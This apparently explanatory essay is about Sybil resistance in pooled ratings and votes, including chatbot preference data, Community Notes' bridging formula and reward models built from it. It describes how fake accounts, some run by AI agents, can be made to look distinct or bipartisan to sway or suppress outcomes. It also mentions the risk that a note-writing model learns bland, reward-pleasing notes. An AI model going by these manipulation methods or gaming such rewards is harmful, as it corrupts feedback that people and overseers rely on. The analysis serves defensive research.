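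In a separate set of runs with 20 percent wrong links, dividing the money according to how many distinct items each account supplied, instead of equally, cut the attacker's payment from 1.80 to 1.38 times the honest payment.

The buyer therefore has to choose how similar two items must be before the software links them. A strict threshold misses altered copies, while a loose one can link everybody through a chain of partial resemblances. The right threshold also depends on the data. A threshold of 0.95 stopped copying in a set of images, but in a set of news articles it let the attacker earn 1.78 times the honest payment. A threshold of 0.90 worked for both.

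### Sixty people who agree

Suppose a developer applies the same idea to opinions. One hundred people, with one account each, vote on whether a chatbot should give short or long answers. Sixty prefer short answers and agree about nearly everything else, so their rating histories look alike and the software puts them in one group. The other 40 prefer long answers but disagree about other things, so the software sorts them into eight groups of five. If each group gets one vote, long answers win 8–1.

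Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a formula for this kind of weighting:

weight of an item = 1 / (number of groups × number of items in its group)

Here each supporter of short answers has a weight of 1/540, and each supporter of long answers has a weight of 1/45, which is 12 times as much. The supporters of short answers make up 60 percent of the people but have only 11 percent of the influence.

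Counting similar accounts as one unfairly reduces the influence of people who have a lot in common. Blind people who use screen readers, for example, may all give low ratings to answers full of tables and emoji, because the software reads those badly. A program that looks for coordinated accounts could easily flag them as a campaign. It might also flag members of a small religious community or a trade union. People with unusual combinations of opinions gain influence, although their opinions don't merit more weight.

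Berriaud and colleagues designed their weights for news feeds, where an influence campaign may post thousands of variations on one claim. Because similarity is a matter of degree, they calculate the weights at many thresholds and average the results. In a small simulation, they started with 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users, and added 20 variants of another post. With equal weights, the campaign filled nearly half the feed. Grouping similar posts cut its share to about that of a few independent posts, but the six independent users also lost visibility. The researchers call this trade-off inherent. Any defence based on similarity has to discount genuine agreement if it looks the same as a campaign.

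Even with a compromise weight, resisting fake accounts can conflict with counting real people equally. Suppose 60 indistinguishable accounts support short answers and 40 clearly distinct people support long ones. If the 60 accounts have a combined weight above 40, one person who owns them all can outvote the 40 people. If their combined weight is 40 or less, they cannot win even if they belong to 60 real people.

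The buyer of data avoids this dilemma. If two strangers submit the same photo, the buyer gains only one photo, so the strangers can reasonably share one payment, just as two accounts held by one person would. Burnat and Davidson note that resisting copies and treating accounts equally conflict only if each contributor has some further entitlement. In a vote, majority responsiveness creates that entitlement, because a second person with the same opinion is owed a second vote.

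Grouping can also reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Under ordinary majority rule, a supporter of long answers would need 21 extra accounts to overturn the 60–40 result. In the grouped vote, a supporter of short answers can overturn the 8–1 result with eight extra accounts, if each behaves differently enough to form its own group. Each account then counts as much as the 60 people together. AI agents could easily produce this variety of behavior.

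If the software compared only the votes on this one question, it would form two groups that always tie, much as under rules that ignore the number of identical ballots. It therefore has to use other behaviour, such as past ratings or when accounts are active, and a careful attacker can vary all of that.

It would be fairer to use similarity to decide which accounts to ask for identification. The 60 look-alikes would still bear an extra burden for agreeing with each other, but those who proved they were different people would keep their votes.

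### Pooling evidence and pooling preferences

A developer who wants to find out whether something is true should give duplicate reports less weight. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has studied the company's accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, all three rely on the same credit-rating report, so their predictions provide far less evidence. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received, even if a different, honest person wrote it.

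Reports alone can't reveal which situation applies. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, both support it. If the second is a copy, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both situations. The best compromise is halfway between the two correct answers, which is wrong by about 0.07 in each.

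Bara tested how much this matters with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. With a single estimate, a range meant to contain the true figure 95 percent of the time did so 94 percent of the time. When Bara combined 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent, the ranges became so narrow that only 26 percent contained the true figure. Repeated readings can correct careless mistakes but not errors in the memo itself. The model also tended to repeat its own mistakes, which made further readings even less useful.

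Grouping the estimates by similarity was a poor way to find those with a common source. Bara replaced the wording of the written explanation that came with each estimate but kept the estimates the same. This changed the number of groups the software found by about 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The software could err by merging different sources or by separating reports from the same source, and at every threshold at least one of these error rates was 85 percent or higher. The test was deliberately artificial and used one model and one task, so it doesn't show that every similarity measure fails this badly.

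The difference between sources and people matters once raters do more than state a preference. Suppose two accounts reject a chatbot's advice about removing a wine stain. How much their rejections should count depends on who controls the accounts and what the developer wants to know.

| Behind the two accounts | Is the advice wrong? | Do people dislike the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| One person who read one website | One piece of evidence | One person |
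| Two people who read the same website | Little more than one | Two people |
| One person who checked two independent sources | Two pieces of evidence | One person |
| Two people who checked independent sources | Two pieces of evidence | Two people |

The second and third rows need opposite treatment. If a magazine column persuades 20 people to prefer short answers, their opinions share a source, but 20 people still prefer short answers. Someone who carefully checks two sources deserves more weight on factual questions, but not a second vote.

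Coyne points out that ratings can also be evidence about what a community thinks. Each person in a representative sample is then a new observation, even if they repeat what others have said. Discounting people who agree with each other would misrepresent public opinion, even if the developer doesn't intend to treat the ratings as votes.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and pooling the answers to each in a way that suits the question. For example, a developer could ask about accuracy and style separately, then look for common sources behind the accuracy answers and count people in the style answers. The usual comparison of two chatbot answers doesn't allow this. A rater may choose answer A because B is false, too long, or both, and the developer records the same choice in each case.

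### Agreement between opposed groups

Some pooling rules use groups differently, favouring answers supported by people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call these bridging rules. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest one, which ranks statements by the rate of agreement in whichever group agrees least. Anthropic also used a bridging rule in Collective Constitutional AI, where it scored statements by multiplying two groups' rates of agreement.

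Suppose there are two groups of 100 accounts, and a statement has the support of 90 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. Its score is the lower of the two, 30 percent. If Ana adds 100 supporting accounts to the first group, support there rises to 95 percent, but the score stays the same. If she instead adds 50 supporting accounts that pass as members of the second group, support there rises to 80 out of 150, and the score becomes 53 percent. If the second group had only 20 members, ten accounts would have the same effect, so smaller groups are easier to infiltrate.

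Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is the best-known system of this kind. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. According to Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, the core of the system predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

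Here μ is the general average, i_u is how generous rater u usually is, and i_n is the note's score. The system uses past ratings to infer a scale that typically matches political orientation, and f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on it. X publishes a note only if i_n reaches about 0.40 and the note meets other conditions.

A simplified example shows why support from one side isn't enough. Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone, raters at 0.5 on the scale all find a note helpful, and raters at −0.5 all find it unhelpful. The ratings fit exactly if f_n is 1 and i_n is 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Another thousand helpful ratings from raters at 0.5 fit the same values, so the note's score stays at 0.2 and X doesn't publish it.

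This protection depends on raters' past ratings reflecting their real views, because the system uses those ratings to infer each rater's position. One person can build up accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this on past data. Among notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7 percent could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for maintaining the accounts.

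Those figures apply only to the core formula. X also searches for similar accounts by looking for ones that repeatedly rate the same notes, which could catch honest people with similar interests. Because of the study, X now calculates a second score from ratings it requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't publish the note. If X asked a random 1 percent of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample.

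Sybils can also block agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters who made up about 20 percent of the pool suppressed every helpful note they targeted without affecting other notes.

Even without Sybils, bridging has a price. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte also shows that a helpful rating can hurt a note. With the other quantities held fixed, the note's score is roughly

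(sum of the amounts by which ratings exceed expectations) / (number of ratings + 9).

If 20 ratings exceed expectations by an average of 0.58, the score is 11.6/29, or exactly 0.40. Another rater, who likes nearly everything, then rates the note as helpful, but this rating exceeds expectations by only 0.2. The score falls to 11.8/30, or 0.393, and the note no longer qualifies. That rater would have helped the note more by not rating it, so the rule doesn't satisfy participation.

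Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on both sides, as those of several notes that X has already published. Under this rule, another supporting rating can never remove a note, as long as the system's estimates of the raters stay fixed. But the rule still infers each account's side from past ratings, so accounts that imitate both sides would count as support from both.

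Bridging rules could soon influence AI training directly. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest training a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note, calculating the note's likely score from those predictions, and rewarding a language model for writing notes that score well. They warn that the language model might learn to write bland notes that offend nobody. Fake agreement in the original ratings could also affect the rewards and, through them, every note the model later writes.

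Bridging suits Community Notes because X can leave a post without a note when the two sides disagree. But a developer choosing between short and long answers has to train the chatbot to give answers of some length. If 60 people want short answers, 40 want long ones and the software puts them in two opposed groups, neither option has support from both. The developer then needs a default, and either group can block a change to it, however small that group is.
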